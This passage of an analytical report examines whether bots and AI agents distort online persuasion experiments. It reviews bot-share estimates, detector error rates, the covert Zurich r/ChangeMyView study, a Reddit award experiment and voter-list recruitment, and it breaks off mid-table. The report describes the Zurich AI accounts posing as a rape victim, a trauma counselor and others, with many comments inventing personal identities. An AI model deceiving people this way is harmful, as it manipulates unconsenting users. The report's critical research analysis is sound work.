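| Twitter | Under 5% | Accounts that logged in on a given day ("monetizable daily active users") | An account that breaks the rules on spam and manipulation | Staff reviewed a random sample | A low figure reassures advertisers and investors |
| Ng and Carley | 21.9% | Accounts in tweets about seven events, 2018–2021 | Any automated account, harmful or not | Score above 0.7 from a program called BotHunter | Carley helped create BotHunter |
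| 5th Column | 64% | 1.27 million accounts the company had analyzed | An account that is "potentially" a bot | The company's own AI score | Promotes its bot detector |
| Pangram | 13.8% | Posts of 50 words or more that users of its browser extension saw | Text that AI wrote, whoever posted it | The company's own text detector | Sells the detector |
| Cloudflare | 57.5% | Requests for web pages | Any software that requests a page | Automatic sorting of traffic | Sells protection against bots |

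Twitter had the best method of the five. Several trained reviewers independently examined each sampled account, with access to private data such as how and when it had registered. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company, criticized the sample as too small. Twitter replied that it sampled 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Twitter v. Musk*, 2022). That is large enough, because if 5% of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts are spam, the margin of error is about half a percentage point.

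A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about bots is that the 5% measures spam. It leaves out automated accounts that follow the rules, such as one that posts weather forecasts, and includes accounts that people use to run scams by hand. Twitter also stopped counting accounts as daily users once it had identified them as spam, so the 5% covers only the spam accounts it had not yet detected. The company had an incentive to report a low number, and CTV News reports that a whistleblower questioned whether it had reason to measure spam properly.

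Daily users include people who log in only to read. If half of all daily users never post, but nearly all bots post, then bots that make up 5% of daily users make up about 10% of the accounts that post. A study that recruits accounts from their tweets draws on the accounts that post.

*Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) reports three estimates of the share of bots in one public archive of tweets. Among the accounts that still existed, 8.6% looked like bots. Another 11.3% of the accounts had disappeared within the past year, and treating all of those as bots raised the estimate to about 20%. Scoring every account on its profile at the time of the tweet gave 16.5%. This last approach is the most relevant to a field experiment, because a bot that the platform deletes next month can still respond to a message today.

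The share of bots in Ng and Carley's data varied widely by topic around the average. Their events included elections, the coronavirus pandemic and two superhero films, and the share reached 43% in the discussion of the 2020 U.S. election. They describe their result as consistent with Musk's claim that at least 20% of Twitter's users were bots, but Musk was talking about all users, while they measured only those who tweeted about particular events. They also note that BotHunter still classified 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, and take this as a sign that it still works. They may be right, but a detector that always misclassified a certain fraction of people as bots would also give a stable figure.

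The 64% is not evidence about X as a whole, because 5th Column did not draw its 1.27 million accounts at random. Its software examines an account along with the accounts that engage with it, so an account with many fake followers would add many bots to the total. The post gives no error rate, and its data end in December 2023.

Pangram's figure counts AI-written posts rather than bot accounts, so it includes a LinkedIn post that a person had AI polish but misses a script that reposts human jokes. The company says its detector wrongly flags only about one human text in 10,000. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, its chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a "lower bound" because people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI posts. That is plausible, but people who see unusually many AI posts may also be more likely to install one.

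Pew Research Center (2026), which does not sell a detector, ran an open version of Pangram's software on web pages. Of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, according to Fortune (2026). Because Pew used Pangram's technology, its result is only a partial check on that technology.

Web traffic is the least relevant of these measures, because one program can request millions of pages without having an account. Osmonbekov cites figures from the company HUMAN Security in which programs collecting training data made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. The company also found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year. This growth matters more for persuasion research, because many studies count clicks.

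### How account detectors work

Researchers outside a platform usually rely on account-level detectors, which rate a whole account instead of a single post. The best known is Botometer, which Askari and colleagues used to filter their Twitter sample. It scores accounts on their profile, posts, timing and connections. Its makers count an account as a bot if software at least partly controls it.

Many accounts are partly automated. Yang and Menczer (2022), who helped develop Botometer, describe "cyborg" accounts that people and software run together, and spammers who post ordinary content as cover. They conclude that mistakes are inevitable wherever a researcher draws the line between bots and people. Ng and Carley used a bot-score cutoff of 0.7, but many other studies use 0.5, which would classify more of the same accounts as bots.

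Someone else can also take control of an account. In 2017, political messages appeared on thousands of accounts, including those of Forbes and BBC America, reportedly after attackers compromised an app that had permission to post there. Companies also sell old accounts with an established history, and Varol points out that platforms rarely check whether an account has a new owner. Bots that never post and only follow each other are almost impossible for outsiders to detect.

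Most bot detectors learn from accounts that people labeled by hand, and people aren't very good at spotting bots. Ng and Carley cite an experiment in which security students identified bots about as well as random guessing. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, complain of "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions" in the field.

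### Why most flagged accounts can be people

Even a fairly accurate detector overcounts bots when they are rare. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but also flags 10% of the people. Out of 1,000 accounts, it flags 45 of the 50 bots and 95 of the 950 people. That is 140 accounts, or 14% of the total, and only about a third of them are bots.

| True bot share | Accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
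|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

Reporting the flagged share as the bot share would give nearly three times the true figure if 5% of accounts are bots, and about eleven times if 1% are. The correction for detector errors that works for survey panels would also recover the true share here, but it requires error rates measured on similar accounts.

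The same detector could still be useful as a filter. Removing all 140 flagged accounts leaves 855 people and 5 bots, so the bot share falls from 5% to 0.6%, but it also removes one person in ten. If the detector tends to flag people who post about politics all day, the study loses some of the people whose opinions researchers most want to measure.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem, because test collections often contain a far higher share of bots than a platform does. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots. The best detector that ignored the text of posts was right 93% of the time when it flagged an account as a bot. With the same error rates, it would be right only about 48% of the time if 5% of accounts were bots.

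### Language models and restricted data

Older detectors partly relied on signs of clumsy automation, such as too many hashtags or links. Language models remove many of those signs. Ng and Carley had three small models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus, and BotHunter gave them an average score of 0.69, just under the cutoff for a bot. The sample was small, but the scores varied widely enough that some of the tweets would easily have passed as human.

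Katyal compared bot detectors that used text with detectors that used an account's history, such as its age and number of followers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the text detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785 when Katyal edited the bots' tweets to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's. The history detector was essentially unaffected. This was a mild test, since a language model would also change the wording. In a harsher test, Katyal altered the measurements of the text directly, and the text detector did slightly worse than guessing.

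Account history therefore looks like the safer signal, but Katyal's data probably make it look better than it is. The accounts are old, and 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. A bot is easier to tell from a celebrity or a news organization than from an ordinary user with 40 followers. An operator can also buy an aged account, or create one and wait.

Outside researchers also have much less data now. Ng and Carley collected about 5 billion tweets before X raised its prices. They calculate that collecting the same number under the 2025 terms would cost $25 million and take 416 years, because the paid plan they considered allows only a million tweets a month. Few teams could repeat such a study to see how language models have changed the share of accounts that are bots.

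X told British members of parliament that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024, according to The Daily Perspective's *X Claims Massive Purge of 800 Million Bot Accounts in 2024* (2026). This figure can't be turned into a share of users, because it leaves out every bot that X missed and could count an operator who opens a new account after every suspension hundreds of times.

### Reddit's known bots

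Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated comments, and two public websites tally these votes. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used the tallies to identify 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes and analyzed everything those accounts had posted. They sorted the bots into 18 types, including moderators, gaming bots and bots that post about politics.

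The number of active bots peaked during the pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for access to its data. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation program, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots on the list combined.

The list doesn't show that Reddit has fewer bots than it used to, because it contains only bots that users recognized, most of which were helpful. Sun and colleagues say that they probably undercount malicious covert bots, which may delete their accounts before collecting ten votes. A bot that passes as a person gets no votes, so the list would probably also miss accounts like the ones that the Zurich team ran on r/ChangeMyView. The study describes Reddit's openly operating bots well, but it doesn't estimate what share of the site's accounts are bots.

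### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can avoid the problem of identifying bots by buying their engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, did this for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia. Between September and November 2025, they published 126 posts on seven platforms and paid commercial sellers €252 for engagement with them. They received about 38,000 likes, 28,000 views, 18,000 comments and 16,000 shares, and traced the engagement to 30,011 accounts.

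The team had bought the engagement, so it could measure how much of it the platforms detected. After five weeks, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
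| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report gives two figures for TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text. More importantly, removing a bot often leaves its engagement in place. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all of the accounts, but 70% of the engagement remained. On Bluesky, all of it remained after four weeks, although some may have disappeared in the fifth, when the team checked the accounts.

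Sellers delivered about three-quarters of the engagement within 72 hours, so an experiment that counts likes after three days would include most of it. When the team reported a sample of the bots, no platform removed more than a quarter of them.

These results approximate each platform's sensitivity, but only for cheap bots that anyone can buy. They don't show how many real people the platforms removed by mistake, or what share of ordinary engagement is fake. An analysis in the report by Cyabra, a company that sells bot detection, found that newer bots use AI to write relevant comments under popular posts by journalists and influencers. Platforms may find these bots harder to catch.

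### Why votes and clicks are weak evidence

A field study could measure persuasion by counting upvotes on an AI-written comment or clicks on a link in it. The NATO center's test shows how cheaply someone can inflate these counts. They may also rise without anyone intending to interfere with the study, as when automated security crawlers visited Seymour and Tully's links.

Votes and clicks would be weak evidence of persuasion even on a platform without bots. People upvote comments they already agreed with or found funny, and they click on links out of curiosity. Neither count records what people believed beforehand.

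Survey answers from people whose identity the researchers have checked are much stronger evidence than upvotes. The researchers can ask for an opinion before and after the treatment, and again a month later to see whether any change lasted. If a participant later turns out to be fake, they can remove that person's answers and redo the analysis. Outside researchers usually can't do this with an upvote count, because the platform doesn't tell them who voted. Survey answers have weaknesses too, such as demand effects.

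### The bot share that matters in a study

An evaluator of a persuasion study needs to know what share of the accounts that saw the treatment and produced the outcome data were bots. That share may be far higher or lower than the platform-wide average.

Bots' share of accounts can understate their share of posts because some bots are extremely active. Twitter's *Retrospective Review* identified 50,258 automated accounts with links to Russia that tweeted about the 2016 U.S. election. They made up 0.016% of all accounts but produced 1% of the election tweets, about 60 times their share of accounts. Before the 2024 British election, Global Witness found ten accounts that looked like bots. They had posted more than 60,000 tweets in a few weeks, with an estimated 150 million views. Any study that samples posts will pick up such bots far more often than one that samples accounts.

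The average can also be too high for a particular study. In Ng and Carley's data, bots made up about 22% of the accounts in a typical event, but only about 7% of the accounts the average person communicated with. Bots mostly retweeted, while people were more likely to reply and quote. A study that counts thoughtful replies might therefore include a smaller share of bots than one that counts retweets of the same message.

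Pangram found a similar split within Reddit. Its detector classified 4.4% of the Reddit posts it scanned as AI-generated, but the rate was 11.6% for posts that start a thread, and it classified 98.1% of replies as human. The people to persuade on r/ChangeMyView are those who start threads, so the 11.6% is more relevant than the average. But it covers all of Reddit and may include many posts that people wrote with AI.

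The published figure closest to what an evaluator needs comes from GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*, for which Cyabra classified about 20% of the accounts that interacted with five of Musk's election posts as bots. The figure is useful because it covers accounts that responded to particular posts, but the classification is the vendor's own. The result also applies only to those five posts, by one of the most famous people on the platform.

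The share of a study's results that comes from bots depends on the outcome measured as well as on how many bots are in the audience. Suppose 10,000 accounts see an AI-written comment, and 5% of them are bots. If 2% of the people and 40% of the bots upvote it, the comment gets 190 votes from people and 200 from bots, so bots cast more than half of the votes. If the researchers instead count written explanations of a changed mind, and the bots are simple scripts that can't write one, none of the explanations come from bots. If some of the bots are AI agents that can write them, bots could account for any share of the explanations.

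Researchers therefore have to estimate this share within their own study. They could copy Twitter's method and have several people review a random sample of the accounts that produced the outcome, in both the treated and control groups. But Twitter's reviewers could see how each account had registered, and outside researchers would need the platform's help to see that.

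## Did the Reddit experiments measure effects on people?

Two research teams have tried to influence Reddit users without telling them, and neither reported checking that those users were people. The University of Zurich team found that AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView earned deltas, the forum's awards for changing someone's view, several times as often as human comments did. Bots probably don't explain that result, although other weaknesses make its size hard to trust. In the second experiment, giving users small awards had almost no effect on what they did next. Bots among the recipients could have helped hide a small effect, but other explanations for the null result are more likely.

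### How the Zurich experiment worked

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts replied to new posts on the forum. A language model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- *Generic*: The models received only the post's title and text.
- *Personalization*: The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
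- *Community Aligned*: The team used a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies and another language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The accounts answered 1,061 posts in all. The team dropped every post that someone later deleted, leaving 478, and reported these results in *Can AI Change Your View?*:

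| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Other users' comments (human baseline) | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The baseline looks about right for the forum. In a smaller hand-labeled sample of its comments, from *ARGUS* (2026), 2.3% had earned a delta.

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, objected that users had not consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI. The experiment's accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform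 participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish.

The main public account of the results is therefore a short abstract. Reddit later let the moderators release the AI comments, but without labels showing which of the three conditions each belonged to, so outsiders can't redo the analysis.

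### How many bots would explain the result?

The team reported no check that the posters were human. Jaidka and Ahmed note that, after the moderators revealed the experiment, some forum members asked whether the researchers could verify this.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, which hid their comments from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting, and the team wrote that users never suggested the comments came from AI. If 13 AI accounts could pass as human commenters, someone else's could pass as human posters, so the lack of complaints about bot posters is weak evidence that there were none.

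One way to judge the threat is to find the tipping point, the bot share at which bots alone would account for the result. Suppose people gave deltas to the AI's comments at the human baseline rate of 2.7%, and bots always gave one. The Generic result of 16.8% would then require:

(1 − π) × 2.7% + π × 100% = 16.8%

Solving for the bot share gives π = 14.1 / 97.3, or 14.5%. Bots that accepted comments less often would have to be more common. If they accepted 75% of comments, the rate at which Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted unsuccessful replies in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the bot share would have to be 19.5%. At GLM-4.7's rate of 27%, it would have to be 58%.

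Nobody knows what share of the forum's posters are bots. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and Pangram's figure for posts that started threads in 2026 was 11.6%. Both figures count AI-written text across Reddit, not bots on this forum. Compared with them, 14.5% looks high for early 2025, but it is still possible.

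The pattern of deltas is better evidence. Bots that gave a delta to every comment would have given them to human commenters too. If 14.5% of posters were such bots, and their posts attracted as many comments as other posts, at least 14.5% of human comments would have earned a delta, but only 2.7% did. Bots could explain the result only if they gave deltas to the AI's comments more often than to human ones.

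To explain the results, bots would also have had to prefer some AI comments to others. Because the team assigned posts at random, each condition should have started with about the same share of bots. Bots that gave a delta to every AI comment could have made up at most 9% of posters, since only 9% of Community Aligned comments earned one. Even with that many bots, people would have given deltas to 8.6% of the Generic comments, about three times the human baseline. However, if the true Community Aligned rate was 14%, the top of its confidence interval, bots could explain nearly all of the Generic result. That would require that no person gave a delta to a Community Aligned comment.

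Bots with certain preferences could conceivably have produced these results. A language model had judged the contest that all of the AI's comments won, so a bot running on a similar model might have given deltas to those comments for the same reasons. It might also have given fewer deltas to the Community Aligned comments because they resembled ordinary forum comments. But these bots would have had to be fairly sophisticated, because a delta requires a written explanation. One of the forum's moderators, commenting on Econlib's *change my view* (2015), thought the minimum was about 200 characters. Someone would also have needed a reason to run the bots, and a person building up a group of fake accounts would gain more by giving deltas to their own accounts than to a stranger's.

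Any user can give a delta, according to the forum's rules as quoted by The Next Web (2019), but the calculation treats the original poster as the only person who can. If the team counted deltas from anyone, bots among the readers could have contributed too, and there are many more readers than posters. Those bots would still have had to pick out the AI's comments.

A few bots could have inflated the result, but they would not explain all of it. If 5% of posters were bots that always gave deltas to Generic comments, people would still have given those comments deltas 12.4% of the time, more than four times the human baseline.

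### Deleted posts and the human baseline

Dropping deleted posts removed 583 of the 1,061 cases (55%) after the AI had replied to them. It is unclear how this affected the share of bots. If Reddit had removed posts by accounts it identified as bots, the remaining sample would contain fewer bots. But people delete posts too, and the AI's reply may have influenced whether they did. A poster who found the reply irritating might have deleted the thread instead of answering. The forum's moderators also enforce a rule about open-mindedness, so they may have removed posts when the posters refused to change their views. Either process would leave a sample of people who were unusually willing to give deltas.

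The political scientist Kevin Munger calls this "classic post-treatment bias" and argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that it could explain the entire effect. A worst-case calculation suggests it couldn't. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 remaining posts produced a delta, or 14.6%. If none of the 583 deleted posts did, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human baseline. Even over the 1,515 threads in the released archive, 70 deltas would be a rate of 4.6%, which is also above the baseline.

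Deletion could therefore account for about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's comments and human ones. The true share is probably smaller, because some deleted posts may have produced deltas. The team didn't report whether the human baseline left out deleted posts. If it did, a fair comparison would lower the human rate too.

A more fundamental problem with the baseline is that the team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but did not assign any to receive a human comment instead. People choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. Munger points out that very few are willing to write as much as a language model does. The median AI comment was 226 words long.

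The AI could also make things up. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the released comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of immigration. An honest commenter wouldn't have relevant personal experience for every thread. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from lying, which human commenters could also do but presumably did less often.

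The comparison favored people in one respect. A human comment counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread of replies it started, so a later argument could earn the delta. The AI accounts posted barely more than one comment per thread, so they almost never had a second chance to earn one.

The team did not verify that the commenters in the baseline were human either. Bots that post worthless comments would lower the baseline and make the AI look better. But if those comments never earned deltas, they would have to make up 84% of the baseline for the true human rate to be 16.8%. Persuasive AI comments from other users would instead make the gap between the AI and humans look too small.

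Only the comparisons among the three AI conditions were randomized. Personalization made no clear difference. The extra training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the deletions could have affected this comparison too. There is fairly good evidence that AI comments persuaded real people on the forum, but much weaker evidence for the team's finding that they were three to six times as persuasive as human comments.

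### The award experiment

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small rewards would make Reddit users more active. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 users who had recently written in one of 12 general-interest forums, such as r/personalfinance and r/explainlikeimfive. They randomly assigned each user to one of nine groups of about 270. One group received nothing. Users in the other eight received a private message and a $1 award, which appears as a public badge.

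Each award came from either an account that looked like an ordinary user's or one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop." The message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or a lottery win. Software ran both kinds of account. Reddit no longer lets outside programs give awards directly, so the researchers automated a web browser to fill in text and click buttons, much as survey-taking agents do. After six months, Reddit shadow-banned two of the human-looking accounts, but the others kept working.

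The researchers chose recipients by these criteria:

- an account at least 30 days old, with no moderator privileges
- between 10 and 499 earlier comments, and fewer than 100 earlier posts
- a recent post or comment of 300 to 3,000 characters with a few upvotes and no downvotes

The researchers also used a word list and GPT-4 to exclude sensitive topics. None of these steps tested whether an account was a bot. The criteria would exclude new accounts, moderation bots and the most active spammers, but an AI agent with an old account and a moderate posting history would pass.

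Oda and colleagues compared each user's activity in the 12 hours after the award with their activity in the week before. None of the eight awards increased how often or how much people wrote. Lottery awards from the bot account seemed to reduce both and make recipients' tone less positive. When the human-looking account praised someone's moral integrity, that person's later contributions received more votes.

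With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. The strongest evidence that the lottery award reduced activity has a p-value of 0.009, meaning a difference at least this large would arise 0.9% of the time if the award did nothing. Correcting for the eight comparisons with the control group raises the p-value to about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of moral praise also disappears under a stricter test.

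### Could bots explain the null result?

Bots that ignore awards would make any effect on people look smaller. The researchers planned for about 250 users per group, which would give an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 20% of users were unresponsive bots, that difference would shrink to 0.024 and the chance of detecting it would fall to about 64%. If 50% were bots, the chance would be about 26%. These figures assume that the bots' activity varies as much as people's.

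A bot share of 20% could therefore hide a real effect in some of the eight comparisons, but it probably wouldn't hide one of that size in all of them. Unresponsive bots also can't turn a positive effect into a negative one. If the lottery award really reduced activity, people or responsive bots must have caused the drop.

Some recipients clearly read their messages. Many sent private replies, usually to say thank you, and they replied more often to the human-looking account than to the bot. They also replied less often to the human-looking account when its message said the award came from a lottery than when it praised their logic or morals. A simple script wouldn't make those distinctions, and although an AI agent might, few operators would have much reason to make one answer private messages.

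The researchers repeated the analysis with only those people in the treatment group who had replied to the human-looking account, which might exclude bots and people who never saw the award. They found clearer signs of a positive effect. But the control group still included everyone, and people who thank a stranger are probably more active on Reddit anyway, so the comparison could show a gain even if the awards did nothing.

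Noise is a more likely explanation for the null result than bots. People post on Reddit in bursts, which makes changes over 12 hours hard to predict, and Oda and colleagues say their nine groups may have been too small. An earlier Reddit experiment that found a positive effect had a sample three times as large, split into only two groups. It also used anonymous awards and took place before Reddit overhauled its award system.

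Reddit users may have become more suspicious as well. Data collection began in April 2025, the month the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed the Zurich experiment. Oda and colleagues speculate that the spread of AI agents has made people online more cautious. If so, bots could have weakened the effect even if every recipient was human, by making people distrust a stranger's award.

### Why covert studies can't simply ask

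A covert study can't ask participants to show an ID or join a video call, because the request would reveal the study. The Zurich team told forum members that it needed this secrecy because people facing a real influence campaign don't know that someone is trying to persuade them.

Some evidence suggests that consent changes behavior. Saha, Gupta and colleagues studied more than 300 Facebook users who had agreed to share their data in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*. They forecast each person's behavior from an average of 82 months of earlier activity, then compared the forecast with what the person did in the five months after joining the study. People with high cognitive ability and low neuroticism immediately posted less, while people who scored high on openness posted more. Because the change depended on these traits, researchers can't correct for it by adding the same amount to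 everyone's results. The study measured posting habits, though, so it doesn't show whether consent makes people harder to persuade.

Researchers can look for bots without contacting anyone. The Zurich team already had a language model read the posting histories of people in the Personalization condition to guess their age and politics. It could have also checked every poster's history for signs of automation, such as posting around the clock. This would have caught only some bots. Reading people's histories without permission was one of the things that angered users, though checking for automation requires much less personal information than guessing someone's ethnicity.

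Reddit could have checked posters' registration and login data without the posters knowing, but the team would have had to tell Reddit about the experiment in advance. The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. One told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they gladly provide data to researchers who approach them first, but wouldn't accept researchers manipulating members.

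In an interview for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst set out conditions for studying people without their consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, there should be no other way to answer the question, and the answer should be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers should also get permission from whoever is responsible for the community, and tell participants afterward so they can withdraw their data. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist had probably made the Zurich study too risky to qualify.

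Telling participants afterward would also give researchers a chance to verify them. They could explain the study and invite each person to confirm their identity through an independent service that doesn't pass on their name. Many people would ignore the message or refuse out of anger, and those who felt the AI had fooled them might be the least willing to help. Those who agreed would be a biased sample, but researchers could use it to check whether the effect also appears among confirmed humans. Oda and colleagues decided against private messages because they thought recipients wouldn't remember the award. They planned a public post instead, which would inform some users but couldn't verify particular recipients.

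Covert experiments can also make people suspicious, which makes later experiments harder to interpret. After the Zurich study, Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans.

A compromise is to recruit people openly but hide what the study is testing. Velez and colleagues did this with the 3,160 participants in their test of covert argument about basic income. Participants still know that researchers are observing them, but the researchers can find out who they are before the persuasion begins.

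## Does recruiting identified people solve the problem?

Researchers who recruit participants openly can check each person's identity before the study begins. This makes it much harder to fill a study with invented people, but a verified participant can still let software read the arguments and answer the questions.

The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues is a good test case because its participants were recruited from official lists of registered voters. Automation by participants probably doesn't explain the main result, that covert persuasion had very little effect, but the paper reports no test for automation.

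### What experiments on survey panels check

Many persuasion experiments recruit from survey panels and leave the identity check to the panel. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. About half came from CloudResearch Connect and half from Prolific. The supplement's section on low-quality data covers a single attention check, which 65 people (2.8%) failed. Removing them barely changed the results. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbot groups in the share who would vote for Harris went from 3.06 to 3.09 percentage points.

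If Connect already required a government ID and a selfie in 2024, as it does now, half of this sample had shown that a real person owned the account. Agents using such accounts could still distort the results, because the effects were small. Among participants who passed the attention check, the two groups differed by 2.98 points on a 100-point scale from Harris to Trump. If 3.7% of participants were agents, as one estimate for Prolific suggests, and the choice of chatbot moved each agent by 30 points, the effect on people would be only 1.9 points.

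A follow-up survey can help distinguish people from agents that keep no record of an earlier conversation. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 84% of participants came back more than a month later, and the gap between the groups in support for Harris was still about 3 points. But the groups did not differ significantly on the other four outcomes that the study compared directly, so this is weak evidence that people had changed their minds.

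Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also tried to keep AI tools out. They recruited 1,242 people on Prolific, some of whom took a quiz while either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person. The researchers told everyone that they would exclude anyone who used AI or searched the web. At the end, they asked quiz takers whether they had done so, but the main text doesn't report the answers.

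Cheating probably didn't create Claude's lead. A quiz taker who got the answers from another chatbot would tend to accept true claims and reject false ones from either kind of persuader, which would make Claude and the human persuaders look more alike. Human persuaders who pasted in AI text would also narrow the difference, but few seem to have done so, since the human persuaders' messages averaged 13 words and Claude's averaged 29.

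In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) excluded 20 people who showed clear signs of using AI. Their 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, then guessed which. They recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time but also mistook about half of their human opponents for AI. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants to tell which other participants are bots.

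### Recruiting from a voter list

Between late June and mid-July 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, using addresses from the states' voter files. Each email included a single-use code for signing up to a chatbot platform they had built.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 4.97 million | 100% |
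| Started the first survey | 7,099 | 0.14% |
| Finished it and enrolled | 4,423 | 0.09% |
| Entered the randomized experiment | 3,160 | 0.06% |
| Answered the final survey | 2,566 | 0.05% |

The codes make bulk fraud difficult. Running a hundred accounts would have required access to a hundred invited mailboxes, and the people who fill opt-in panels with fake accounts could not sign up without an invitation. Each code also links an account to a voter record, which lists details such as age and whether the person voted in recent elections.

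A code sent to a voter by email doesn't show who used it. A relative with access to the mailbox could have entered the code, or the voter could have passed it on. Comparing each participant's stated age with the voter file would catch some of these cases, but not a voter who signed up honestly and later had software hold the conversations.

The low response rate makes this concern harder to dismiss. Only about one in 700 invited voters started the first survey, so a kind of person who is very rare among voters could be common among participants. Suppose one in 10,000 invited voters likes the idea of earning money by having software chat for them. If all 497 of them accepted the invitation and stayed, they would make up 16% of the 3,160 people in the experiment.

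The people who joined also differed from voters in general. Democrats made up 39% of the voter files but 52% of participants, while Republicans made up 31% of the files but 16% of participants. Participants were more likely to have voted in 2022 (61%, compared with 48%). Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect on these participants, but the effect on all voters could differ.

### Paying people to chat

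Participants used the platform for about four weeks before the experiment began. Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to eight weeks with the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income, and 1,738 to an unmodified one. Of those 1,738, 632 also had the openly persuasive conversation in the final survey, and the other 1,106 were the control group.

Every participant earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and $10 for the final survey. The payments seem to have made people use the platform more. The average participant held about 11 conversations before the experiment and 64 (about eight a week) during it.

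A quota like this gives people a reason to automate, and at least some participants already used AI regularly. The researchers had asked those people to have their usual chatbot write a summary of their preferences for the new platform. But the financial incentive was small, because each participant had only one account and could earn only $32 for eight weeks of chats.

People could also have met the quota without automating anything. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers therefore added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Someone in a hurry might have clicked on a suggestion and ignored the reply, so the covert argument could not have persuaded them any more than it could have persuaded a bot.

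Velez and colleagues think their incentives probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. That is likely if people read what the chatbot wrote, but payment can also produce conversations that nobody reads. The researchers ran the website and had the transcripts, so they could have looked for repeated prompts or recorded how participants typed, but the paper reports neither check.

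### Could automation explain the small covert effect?

Velez and colleagues translated the covert effect of 0.034 SD and the open effect of 0.36 SD into votes on a hypothetical proposal for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Unequal dropout probably did not cause this gap, because about 81% of each group answered the final survey. But automation could have affected the two results differently, depending on which parts of the study people automated.

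| What software does | Covert effect | Open effect |
|---|---|---|
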